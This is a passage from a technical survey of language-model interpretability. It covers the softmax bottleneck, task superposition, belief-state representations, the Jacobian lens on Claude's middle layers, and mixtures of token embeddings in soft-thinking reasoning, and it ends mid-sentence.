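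Recent work mostly suggests that the output layer can express more than the rank argument implies. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely word in every context its correct probability, to any desired precision. For example, if all the unembedding vectors are placed around a circle, lengthening a state that points at a word raises that word's probability from an equal share towards 100%. The next most likely words would then be its neighbours on the circle, whether or not they fit the context.

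In *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) extend this to several words at once. They show that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top candidates, and support this with tests on trained matrices. The geometry of random vectors makes the result plausible. In 4,096 dimensions, the sum of 20 random unit vectors has an inner product of about 1 with each of the 20, and typically about ±0.07 with any other random unit vector. Adjusting the weight on each vector in the sum can then set the 20 logits exactly.

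Trained vectors sometimes nearly form parallelograms, which random vectors almost never do. A model could therefore handle most sets of candidates well and still fail when the candidates are "king" and "woman". *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as partly limiting models in practice.

Izzo tested the rank limit on real text by fitting the next-word frequencies of about 84,000 contexts with a table of logits of rank 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table matched the frequencies far more closely than the predictions of any trained Pythia model did, even the largest, so the output layer did not limit the models on these contexts. But the test was fairly easy, because the next word was close to certain in half of the contexts, and 84,000 contexts are few compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions in Pythia's training. Izzo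 leaves open whether a low-rank fit would still work with many more contexts.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that tables of logits were close to low-rank in a wide range of models. This was true even when the columns covered longer continuations, where the output layer alone does not limit the rank, so low rank may be partly learned. Because the tables contain models' predictions, they can't show whether language itself has a higher rank.

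The LessWrong post *neural networks learn bloom filters* describes one way a network might write several candidates into a narrow state. A tiny network, trained to give a few chosen tokens equal probability, learned something resembling a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set compactly but occasionally includes false members. Each word has a few coordinates, and the network switches on the coordinates of every chosen word. If "coffee" uses coordinates 1 and 2, "tea" uses 3 and 4, and "milk" uses 2 and 3, then choosing "coffee" and "tea" also switches on both of milk's coordinates, and all three words get the same logit. Such false members are rare when the state is larger and the coordinates are well spread. According to the post, there is no evidence of this mechanism in real language models.

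The bottleneck may do more harm during training than in the finished model. The loss produces a correction for every word's logit, but the earlier layers receive only d numbers, the sum of the unembedding vectors weighted by those corrections. Godey and Artzi found that the part lost in this step had 95–99% of the correction's length in five model families. The surviving part still has 14–31% of the original length, because the two parts are at right angles and their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem.

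To test whether the output layer's rank matters, Godey and Artzi trained eight models with the same transformer layers but output layers of rank 32 to 4,096. Models with higher ranks always learned faster. The rank-4,096 model needed a sixteenth of the training text to match the rank-32 model's final loss, and it had an advantage even over the rank-2,048 model. These runs don't show whether a low rank limits what the output layer can express or what the model can learn through it. To separate the two, Godey and Artzi used an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions are enough to express its predictions, yet models with 576 dimensions failed to learn it properly when the vocabulary was very large. The amount of training text was fixed, so larger vocabularies also meant fewer examples of each symbol, which may explain some of the failures.

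To test whether the output layer can produce a desired distribution over a particular set of label words, such as 50% "king" and 50% "woman", an experimenter can keep the unembedding vectors fixed and search for the final state whose output comes closest to it. If no state comes close, the output layer can't produce that distribution. If some state does but the model never reaches such a state, the cause lies in the earlier layers or in how they were trained.

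## Prompts that mix several tasks

A prompt can make several answers correct at once. If half of its examples pair a country with its capital and the other half pair a country with its continent, the answer for the next country could follow either pattern. In task superposition, the model gives substantial probability to both answers.

### Even mixtures, uneven answers

Xiong and colleagues tested four mixtures on GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B, with 100 prompts for each. Every prompt contained 20 examples of each task in random order, followed by one query. They then calculated the probability of each task's complete correct answer.

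| Tasks in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Add two numbers, answering in digits, English, French or Spanish | Llama-3 preferred digits, Qwen preferred English, GPT-3.5 had no strong preference |
| Name a country's capital, name its continent, or capitalize its name | GPT-3.5 strongly preferred the capital |
| Copy the first number, copy the second, or add them | Nearly all the probability went to the three correct answers |
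| Give a word's first or last letter, in lower or upper case | Last letters got almost nothing, and incorrect outputs got a good deal |

In every mixture, each model gave at least two tasks a median probability clearly above zero. But the probabilities were often unequal, even when the prompt contained the same number of examples of each task. For 91 + 83, Llama-3 gave the four forms of the correct sum probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%.

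Xiong and colleagues also compared Qwen-1.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, giving them 60 examples drawn from six tasks, such as doubling or squaring a number. Larger models usually ranked more of the six correct answers among their six most likely outputs. The probabilities they assigned to these answers also matched each task's share of the examples more closely, including when half of the examples came from one task.

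Task superposition doesn't require mixed prompts in training, at least for simple tasks. Large models may have learned to handle mixed prompts by training on mixed text, so Xiong and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters on prompts that each contained only one task. Each task was to output the character at a fixed position in an eight-character string. When they later mixed examples for positions 2 and 6 equally, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5, and the probabilities roughly followed the mix as they varied it. A second model, trained to add a fixed number, behaved similarly.

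### Averaging task vectors

If a hidden state can represent one task, an average of two such states might represent both. Xiong and colleagues tested this with task vectors taken at the answer position in a middle layer of Llama-3 8B. On a two-dimensional plot, vectors from mixed prompts lay between those from the separate tasks. An even mix of three tasks fell near the centre, and a mix of two fell roughly on the line between those two tasks. However, the researchers chose the plot's axes to separate the tasks, so it shows little about the other dimensions.

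They then inserted a weighted average into a prompt that had a query but no examples:

v = λ v_1 + (1 − λ) v_2

This gave both tasks' answers substantial probability, so averaging can produce task superposition. Compared with mixed examples, however, more probability went to irrelevant outputs, and the split between the two answers followed λ less closely. When the tasks were translation into German and Italian, irrelevant outputs together got a large share of the probability, although the two correct answers usually still ranked first and second. Some mismatch is expected because averaging states is not the same as averaging probabilities, even at the last layer.

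A vector from one position may also leave out part of a task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested tasks whose answers had several parts separated by commas. A vector taken from the colon before the answer did not carry the later parts. Inserting states from the matching commas worked better, but not as well as inserting a vector for a single task. A single averaged vector is also less useful for some categorization tasks because they have only local task vectors.

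Xiong and colleagues also proved that a seven-layer transformer with K attention heads per layer can perform K tasks in superposition. For each example in the prompt, the network applies all K tasks to the input and compares each result with the given answer. A difference near zero identifies the task behind that example. The network then weights its K predictions for the query by each task's share of the examples.

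The proof sets the network's weights by hand, so it shows what a transformer can do but doesn't show that training would produce such weights. This network would also give each form of 91 + 83 a probability of 25%, which Llama-3 does not.

### The output as a sum over tasks

Xiong and colleagues suggest thinking of the output as a sum over possible tasks:

P(answer | prompt) ≈ Σ_k P(answer | task k, prompt) P(task k | prompt)

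The second factor is the posterior, the probability of each task given the prompt. Xiong and colleagues call this Bayesian reading of task superposition an over-simplification.

An answer can get a low probability because the model gives its task little weight or because the model can't do the task well. Either could explain the results on the last-letter tasks. The models may have recognized the task but failed at it, since spelling is hard for a model that receives whole words as tokens. A prompt with only last-letter examples would help separate the two explanations.

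The sum can fit almost any output if one is free to choose the task weights afterwards. To test it, one has to assume something about where the examples come from. Suppose one task produced the whole prompt apart from occasional errors, and each example is ten times as likely under its own task as under the other. After n_A examples of task A and n_B of task B, the odds of A over B are

prior odds × 10^(n_A − n_B)

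When a prompt has equal numbers of examples of each task, their evidence cancels and only the prior odds remain. This fits the models' uneven preferences, because Llama-3 could have a prior for digits and Qwen a prior for English. But 12 examples of one task and 8 of the other would multiply the odds by 10,000, whereas the small GPT-2's output roughly followed the proportions in the prompt.

Suppose instead that each example's task is drawn separately, with unknown shares. The expected share of task k is then

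(n_k + a_k) / (N + A)

where N is the number of examples, a_k is the strength of the prior for task k, counted in examples, and A is the sum of these strengths. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) draws a similar contrast between a predictor that averages over the tasks seen in training, weighted by the posterior, and one that uses frequencies in the prompt.

This second assumption explains the result for the small GPT-2 but not for Llama-3. If a form of the sum with 20 examples gets only 11%, N + A must be at least 20/0.11, or about 180. The prior would then have to carry as much weight as about 100 examples, more than the 80 in the prompt. With a prior that strong, the model would be unsure of the task even after seeing 20 examples of a single task. So neither assumption explains both results, although the sum is still a convenient description.

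Conflicting examples are a harder test. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four models tasks that they could do only by learning a rule from the prompt, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. Corrupting one example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when the other seven examples were correct. When the corruption changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong in the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

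When seven examples support the correct rule, one supports another, and there is no strong prior, both versions of the Bayesian reading make the correct rule the most likely. They also make the order of the examples irrelevant, but in Jiao and colleagues' experiments, how much a corrupted example hurt performance depended on its position. Probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers, while the logit lens showed confident predictions only in late layers. The models seem to have represented both rules and then weighted them badly.

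A single ambiguous example can have a similar effect. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to name the maker of a product. One example in the prompt paired a North Korean missile with North Korea, which is both its maker and its country. The model then answered "America" instead of "Dodge" for the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. Using the logit lens, they had identified attention heads whose outputs correspond to words that describe a task, such as "company". The ambiguous example weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened those for naming a country. They connect this result to task superposition but describe the analysis as exploratory.

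### Belief states

Belief-state geometry explains why a model would keep several possibilities in one hidden state. It starts from a process with hidden states, meaning conditions that affect the next symbol but that an observer can't see directly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a process that produces 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading in the middle doesn't know which step comes next. Their belief state is the probability they give to each possibility:

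| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

If b(i) is the current probability of hidden state i and x is the next symbol, the new belief is

new b(j) ∝ Σ_i b(i) P(x, j | i)

where P(x, j | i) is the chance that the process produces x and moves from state i to state j.

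The reader considers 0 and 1 equally likely before seeing anything and again after "1, 0". But if the next digit is 1, the chance of a 0 after that is 2/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. A predictor that kept only its next-digit probabilities would lose this difference, so an optimal recurrent network must keep the belief state. The argument is less direct for a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens, so Shai, Marzen and colleagues treat the claim that transformers keep the belief state as a hypothesis to test.

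Researchers trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states. The possible belief states about this process form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear map from the transformer's final 64-number hidden state reproduced this pattern. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest, while shuffling the belief states among the inputs destroyed the pattern.

In a second process, many belief states predicted the same next symbol. No single layer represented these states well, but a linear map from all the layers together recovered them well. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) better than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). This is good evidence that the model kept information beyond its next prediction. It also means one hidden state may hold only part of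 a belief.

These processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, and the experiments did not test how the network updates its beliefs. Linear readability is an empirical finding, not a requirement, since a hand-built transformer solves the second process without representing the beliefs linearly. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that trained recurrent networks and transformers both represent beliefs linearly.

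### Several hypotheses without feature superposition

A belief over k hypotheses needs only k − 1 dimensions, because the probabilities add up to 1. Take the three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier triangle, but let them stand for three possible tasks with probabilities b_1, b_2 and b_3:

h = b_1 v_1 + b_2 v_2 + b_3 v_3

b_i = (1 + 2 v_i · h) / 3

The second line recovers every probability exactly. When the directions stood for independent features, h = 0 could mean that all three were active or that none was, but for a belief it can only mean that each task has probability one third. A hidden state can therefore carry several competing hypotheses without holding more independent features than it has dimensions.

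A belief over many hypotheses can need more dimensions than the residual stream has. Shai, Marzen and colleagues expect this to be true of the full belief for natural language, so a model would have to compress it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found one form of compression. They trained transformers on symbols that combined the outputs of five independent processes. The belief about each process takes two dimensions, so five separate beliefs take 10, while a joint belief over all combinations would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states, and each process had its own nearly perpendicular subspace. Wider networks also kept the beliefs separate. Within each subspace, directions overlapped because similar beliefs had similar representations, even though the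 network had spare dimensions.

### Beliefs in more realistic models

The evidence is weaker for ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B along one of eight directions as it wrote text. The active direction usually stayed the same from token to token but occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring. A small transformer trained on this text represented the belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A linear map from its hidden state identified the direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew the whole process.

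A control model, trained on text where the direction jumped at random instead of moving to a neighbour on the ring, reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the fit doesn't depend on learning how the hidden variable moves. The two models did equally well before the first change of direction, when knowing the ring's order could not help.

Pretrained models also hold separate context variables in one state. In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) wrote documents that switched language every three sentences and topic every four. In ten models, probes on the same middle-layer state predicted how many sentences had passed since each kind of switch. Accuracy was 84–96% for language and 40–53% for topic, compared with 33% by chance. Removing the language subspace eliminated 84% of the language probe's above-chance accuracy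 and only 2.8% of the topic probe's. The two subspaces were closer together than chance would predict. The smallest angle between them was 54 degrees, compared with 80 for unrelated subspaces.

The study's case for coexistence is missing only an edit that selectively changes the models' answers. Moving the state along the language subspace changed the probe's reading but had no consistent, specific effect on the text the models predicted.

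A model's beliefs about a continuous quantity can form a curve in its hidden states. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B random numbers from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions came to match it. As the mean changed, the hidden states followed a curve. Moving a state in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards one of 700 made the predicted distribution too wide halfway, while following the curve kept it closer to the right width. The curve doesn't rule out a linear encoding of probabilities, because normal distributions with different means also form a curve in the space of probabilities. The halfway point on a straight line between these two distributions, each with a standard deviation of 100, is an even mixture with a standard deviation of 224.

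Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, connect belief states with the averaging of task vectors. They trained small transformers on sequences that each came from one of a few tasks, such as rolling one of three loaded dice. In most layers, the hidden state was approximately

h ≈ mean + Σ_k b_k θ_k + a part for the current token

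where θ_k is the vector for task k. The weights b_k closely followed the exact posterior. When the experimenters replaced them with random weights, the output moved towards the corresponding mixture of predictions, so the network was using these weights.

Even in these small models, the account failed in two cases. Networks trained on many tasks used a different, nearly perpendicular subspace for tasks absent from training. When sequences contained brackets to match, the hidden state encoded the whole history of brackets instead of a compact summary.

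Most of the 12 pretrained models tested showed the same pattern on word tasks, such as giving antonyms. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weight on the correct persona, out of three, rose from 1/3 to 0.95 as the number of that persona's statements in the prompt grew from 0 to 128. Yan and colleagues did not intervene in these larger models. The averaging experiment in Llama-3 8B provides some causal evidence for models of this size, but it only partly reproduced the effect of mixed prompts.

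Yan and colleagues used only single-task prompts, so they did not test whether the weights in a mixed prompt follow a posterior or the tasks' shares of the examples. An experimenter could test this by increasing the number of examples from 10 to 100 while keeping a 60–40 mix of two tasks. The weights should move towards the majority task if they follow a posterior that assumes one task per prompt, and stay near 60–40 if they follow the shares.

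## How many candidate words are active in the middle layers

The weights on task vectors show which tasks a hidden state supports, but not which words the model might say. The logit lens often shows only nonsense in the middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives more readable lists of words there. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used the lens mainly on their company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate how many words are active in a single state. They count a word as active if its vector makes up more of the state than chance would explain, whether or not the word is a possible answer.

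### From a small push to a word

Adding a small vector to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t changes the last layer's state at position t and at every later position t′. If the vector is small enough, the change at each of these positions is approximately a d × d matrix, called the Jacobian, multiplied by the vector. Each entry of the Jacobian gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the earlier state.

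The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, because a model can use the same information in different ways. To keep only the general tendency, the experimenters averaged it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and over all pairs of positions with t′ at or after t:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The lens uses this average in place of all the remaining layers, then applies the usual rescaling, unembedding and softmax:

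lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where the rows of U are the unembedding vectors. Apart from the rescaling, word w gets the score

u_w · (J_ℓ h_ℓ) = v_w · h_ℓ, with v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w

Each word therefore has its own vector v_w at each layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that v_w is also the direction in which a small change to the hidden state raises the word's score the most, on average over contexts.

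For example, let u_soccer = (1, 0) and u_piano = (0, 1), and suppose the later layers swap the state's two numbers. A middle-layer state of (0.5, 2) becomes (2, 0.5), and the model outputs "soccer". The logit lens leaves out this swap and ranks "piano" first. The Jacobian of the later layers is the swap, so the Jacobian lens ranks "soccer" first.

However, averaging can hide differences between texts. Suppose the later layers also add the old second number to the new second number in half of all texts, and subtract it in the other half. These effects cancel in the average, so the lens still ranks "soccer" first. But in the texts where the layers add the old number, the final state is (2, 2.5), and the model outputs "piano".

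### Three lenses on the same state

The tuned lens is an older method that also puts a linear map before the unembedding, but it gets the map by training.

| Lens | What comes before the unembedding | Where the map comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing except the rescaling | No map |
| Tuned lens | A linear map plus a constant | Training to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | The average Jacobian | Average effect of small changes on present and later outputs |

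Of the three, the tuned lens predicts the model's next word best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is the worst through most of the network. This is a drawback only if one wants to predict the output. On one prompt, the model had to work out that the planet in question was Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens showed meaningless fragments until more than halfway through the network, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through. (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues give layers as percentages of the model's depth.)

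The Jacobian lens was tested on six sets of prompts built with known intermediate words, such as "Mars". It recovered these words more reliably than the other lenses on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

Open models show a similar pattern. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, applies two of the lenses to a 34-layer Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" is the Jacobian lens's top word at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appears in the logit lens only after layer 26. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searched Minerva-7B for words that the model represented but did not output. At 61–94% of the model's depth, the Jacobian lens detected 25 cases and the logit lens 21. The difference was as small at other depths, so the logit lens, which takes less compute, is nearly as good for some purposes.

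Much of the lens's gain over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later words. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives the example of a sentence that mentions Michael Jordan. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan", but it may well come later. Versions of the lens that ignore later positions scored only slightly better than the logit lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the lens mathematically as an expectation over future outputs, and finds that this expectation reduces to a few concepts over a short stretch of text.

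### Ten candidates and a swap

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues told Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. They read the lens at the token just before the answer. For each of 14 categories, they ranked ten candidate answers by lens score and by output logit. The two rankings usually agreed closely, and more so at later layers.

They then changed the answer. At a middle layer, one can write the state as

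h_ℓ = a v_soccer + b v_rugby + rest

where the rest is at right angles to both word vectors. The swap exchanges a and b. If a is 3 and b is 0.5, the new state contains 0.5 of "soccer" and 3 of "rugby", and everything else stays the same. After this swap at every token position, Claude answered "Rugby" instead of "Soccer". The experimenters repeated the test with replacements from outside the model's ten most likely outputs, and the swap moved the replacement into the top five in 88% of trials.

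Some of this success follows from how the vectors were chosen. The lens picks directions that raise a word's score, and near the end of the network, adding such a direction is almost the same as raising the word's logit. Two further tests are more informative.

The first experiment found concept vectors in a different way. The experimenters recorded the state just before Claude answered "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the result into a sum of 16 word vectors and a remainder, then rescaled both parts to the same size. The word-vector part held only 6–7% of the variance before rescaling, but swapping along it put the replacement in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

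In the second, the swapped word was not the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swaps gave the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers directly, so the model evidently used the animal to work out the number. If "ant" had worked only because its vector contained some of "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

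### Counting the word vectors

It is tempting to conclude from the ranking of ten sports that the state held ten candidates. But related words have overlapping vectors, so a state that contains one of them gives the others high scores too. Take

v_soccer = (1, 0), v_football = (0.8, 0.6), v_piano = (0, 1)

and a state of (2, 0), which is just twice v_soccer. "Soccer" scores 2 and "football" scores 1.6, although one vector is enough to describe the state.

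Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for the shortest good description. They approximated each state by

h_ℓ ≈ c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + … + c_K v_K

where every c is zero or positive and K is small. The limit on K is essential because, as with the senses of "tie", there are otherwise endlessly many such sums. Their algorithm searches for a good set of vectors one at a time. To decide how many are active, they increased K until the next word vector improved the approximation by less than one from an equally large set of random directions.

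By this measure, almost no words are active in the first third of the network. The median number of active words then rises to about 25 and stays there through the middle layers, from roughly 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Together, the active word vectors explain at most 10% of the variance of the states beyond what the random directions explain.

As *J-Space* points out, this does not mean that words occupy 10% of the dimensions. Twenty-five directions would take up only 0.6% of the dimensions in a state of 4,096 numbers, and a different 25 can be active in the next state. The word vectors for the whole vocabulary span most of the space at these layers. Much of the remaining variance probably concerns the mechanics of text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and found that at most about 15% of its features lined up with a few word vectors, excluding features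 that simply produce the next word. Typical features outside this group tracked details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

A short description can still name the wrong words. With the vectors above, a state built from two parts "soccer" and one part "piano" is (2, 1). "Football" matches this state best, with a score of 2.2, so a step-by-step search would start with "football". It would then reproduce the state exactly with 1.67 "football" plus 0.67 "soccer", leaving out "piano". In thousands of dimensions a mistake this large is less likely, but the search can still choose a near-synonym instead of the correct word.

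### Lists of words

Lists of words give a more practical measure of capacity. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude comma-separated lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a list word as present if it ranked among the top 25 words of the whole vocabulary at any middle layer.

When the words in the list were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma. This number stayed the same as the list grew, because older words dropped out as new ones came in. Only one or two words were present at a single layer 79% of the way through the network, and the total is about six because different layers hold different words.

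Lists from one category gave very different results. After the single word "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". Within the first few items, it showed nearly all 80 words of the category, including those that Claude had not yet read. There was room for so many because the experimenters took the top 25 words from each of about 14 layers in this range, which gives some 350 places. The state probably represented the category, whose direction overlaps with the vectors of all its members, since Claude could hardly have been remembering words it had not seen.

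The category could also change quickly. When colours followed eight animals, colour words made up most of the candidate list after a single colour. In input lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed present throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the start of the next block.

These numbers measure what is active at one position, not what the model can remember. The model can still use attention to retrieve an earlier word from that word's position, so it doesn't have to store the word at the comma. The task also didn't require the model to keep six words active, so the experiment doesn't show the most it could keep active.

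Another test came closer to measuring a limit by giving the model two things to hold in mind while it copied an unrelated sentence. With citrus fruits and farm animals, when one topic was present at a token, the other was too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they did not interfere. When the sum 3² − 2 replaced one of the topics, the sum and the fruit shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%. The answer to the sum reached the lens's top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model was given only the sum. The number of things the model can hold at once therefore seems to depend on what it is doing with them. The result was different when a single word was ambiguous. When the input mixed two country names, the middle layers mostly settled on one.

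### Why 25 active words are not 25 answers

Several active words may express one idea. One autoencoder feature had "limits", "Limit", "limit" and "lím" among its top words, and it activated on phrases that contain none of them, such as "strictly positive". In their commentary on the paper, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache argue that such repetition inflates the count of 25. They prefer to think of a state as one overall context instead of dozens of separate contents, and they cite the list results in support.

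The count can also be too low. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that a model may have concepts with no matching token, which this method can't count. Their example is the word "dog", which doesn't distinguish a dog that acts from one that is acted upon. A list of active words also doesn't show how the words relate to one another. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, the list doesn't show that the spider has the legs.

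Even words for separate ideas are not always competing answers. When Claude had to give the Chinese word for the opposite of "small", the lens showed "opposite" (the operation), "big" (its result) and "Chinese" (the output language) at various layers. Active words can also be answers to different questions. Nanda explains that at Michael Jordan's name, a model looks up both "basketball" and "Chicago" before it can predict whether the text will mention his sport or his city.

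A word may be active in the early middle layers because the model has to avoid it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre. They asked Claude to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" from the early middle layers hardly affected the first task, but it made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake in the second. Removing it from the late middle layers made "France" less likely in both tasks.

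### When several answers are correct

A request such as "list three cities in the United States" has many correct answers, and the model must not repeat itself. It could recall one new city at each step, or recall several each time and rule out those already listed. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to name three cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. They kept only the cases where all three answers were correct, which left 122 of 168 countries and 261 of 2,077 artists for Llama.

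One study applied the unembedding to the output of each attention layer and MLP at the last token before each of a model's three answers. In the middle layers, attention brought in the subject, such as the country. From there on, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers at every answer step, including those the model had already given. From layer 28 of 32, both attention and the MLPs lowered the logits of earlier answers. The last layers then raised the answers again, especially the new ones.

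Suppose the MLPs always add 5, 4 and 3 to the logits of three cities, and listing a city later subtracts 3 from its logit:

| Step | First city | Second city | Third city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **5** | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | **4** | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | **3** |

The model outputs the cities in order even though its recall is the same each time. In the real models, the promotion grew stronger from step to step.

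Yan and Jia also tested which tokens the models depended on. They added noise to the subject or to the earlier answers, then restored the original output of attention or an MLP at one place at a time. Restoring the most important places raised the probability of the predicted answer by about 0.55 or more. To see what attention took from a token, they applied the unembedding to that token's contribution alone. For the MLPs, they blocked attention from the last token to the token of interest and measured how the MLPs' outputs changed. Earlier answers helped the MLPs promote answers in general, and also caused attention to suppress the answers already given.

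This is good evidence that one state can support several answers to the same question. It is more direct than the evidence from the 25 active words, because every word here is a correct answer. It covers only the three answers that each model went on to give, so it does not show that the models recalled every city they knew. The logits are also averaged over many prompts, so the average can be positive for all three answers even if some prompts promote only two of them.

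A model can promote three answers without making them equally likely outputs. In the table, the second city's logit at the first step is 4, one less than the first city's, so its probability is 37% as high. Later suppression can widen such gaps, so we can't use the output probabilities alone to count the recalled answers.

### Limits of the lens

The most obvious limit is the lens's vocabulary. If a model splits "photosynthesis" into several tokens, the lens can show only a fragment such as "phot". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built a partial remedy, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages in which that word would naturally come next, averaged the hidden states at the end of these passages, and adjusted the averages for the states' overall mean and covariance. Swapping the resulting vectors for "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" changed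 the model's answer for a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German", while swapping only the first token of each name could not. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but it sometimes showed the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. A larger vocabulary could lower the count of 25 by replacing several fragments with one word, or raise it by revealing concepts that had no word before.

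Because the lens uses one average map for every context, it fits some words better than others. In one experiment, researchers swapped items such as two countries or two numbers across prompts that asked different things about them. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with number words. Swaps failed most often when the original word had been only weakly active. The model may handle small numbers without the lens's vectors, or represent them in directions that do not match the words. In the second case, the count of active words would miss them.

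It is also unclear whether the first third of the network contains no active words. Barez and colleagues list the noisy early readings among the lens's main limitations, and the method can't distinguish a state with no active words from one it fails to read. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues sometimes couldn't make sense of the top words, even in the middle layers.

Several of the numbers depend on choices the experimenters made. They call the limit on K somewhat arbitrary and used 10, 16 or 25 vectors in different experiments. The count of six words present in unrelated lists depends on the cut-off at rank 25, although the main contrasts between lists held at other cut-offs.

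Nanda and two colleagues tried to reproduce some of the results in Qwen 3.6 27B. Twenty-five texts were enough to build a usable lens. Swapping the item represented inside the model had a weak positive effect. The lens recovered intermediate words well in multilingual prompts, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda says these failures could be due to errors in the replication or to a weaker model. In two-step questions, swapping the final answers always worked better than swapping the intermediate words. The questions may have been too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are closely related.

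Nanda finds the evidence for shared intermediate representations convincing, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others. The replication did not include the counts of active words or the list experiments, so the figures of 25, six, and one or two come only from Anthropic's own models.

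## When a mixture of candidates collapses to one

A final hidden state can support several next words, but a model generating text normally picks one token and passes only that token's embedding to the next step. A model that reasons in words before answering (chain of thought) therefore commits to one token at a time. A mixture of embeddings could pass on several candidates at once, and some researchers hope this would let a model follow several lines of reasoning in parallel. In most experiments with ordinary language models, however, the mixture collapses, meaning that later layers treat it as just one of the embeddings in it.

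### Feeding the alternatives back in

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, replace each reasoning token with the mixture

e = p_1 e_1 + p_2 e_2 + …

where e_k is the embedding of token k and p_k is the probability the model has just given it. They keep only the most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities. Once the most likely token is the one that ends the reasoning, the model writes its answer in ordinary text. The method needs no training.

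Their argument starts from the fact that the probability of an answer y is an average over the possible next tokens. They approximate this average with a single run on the average embedding:

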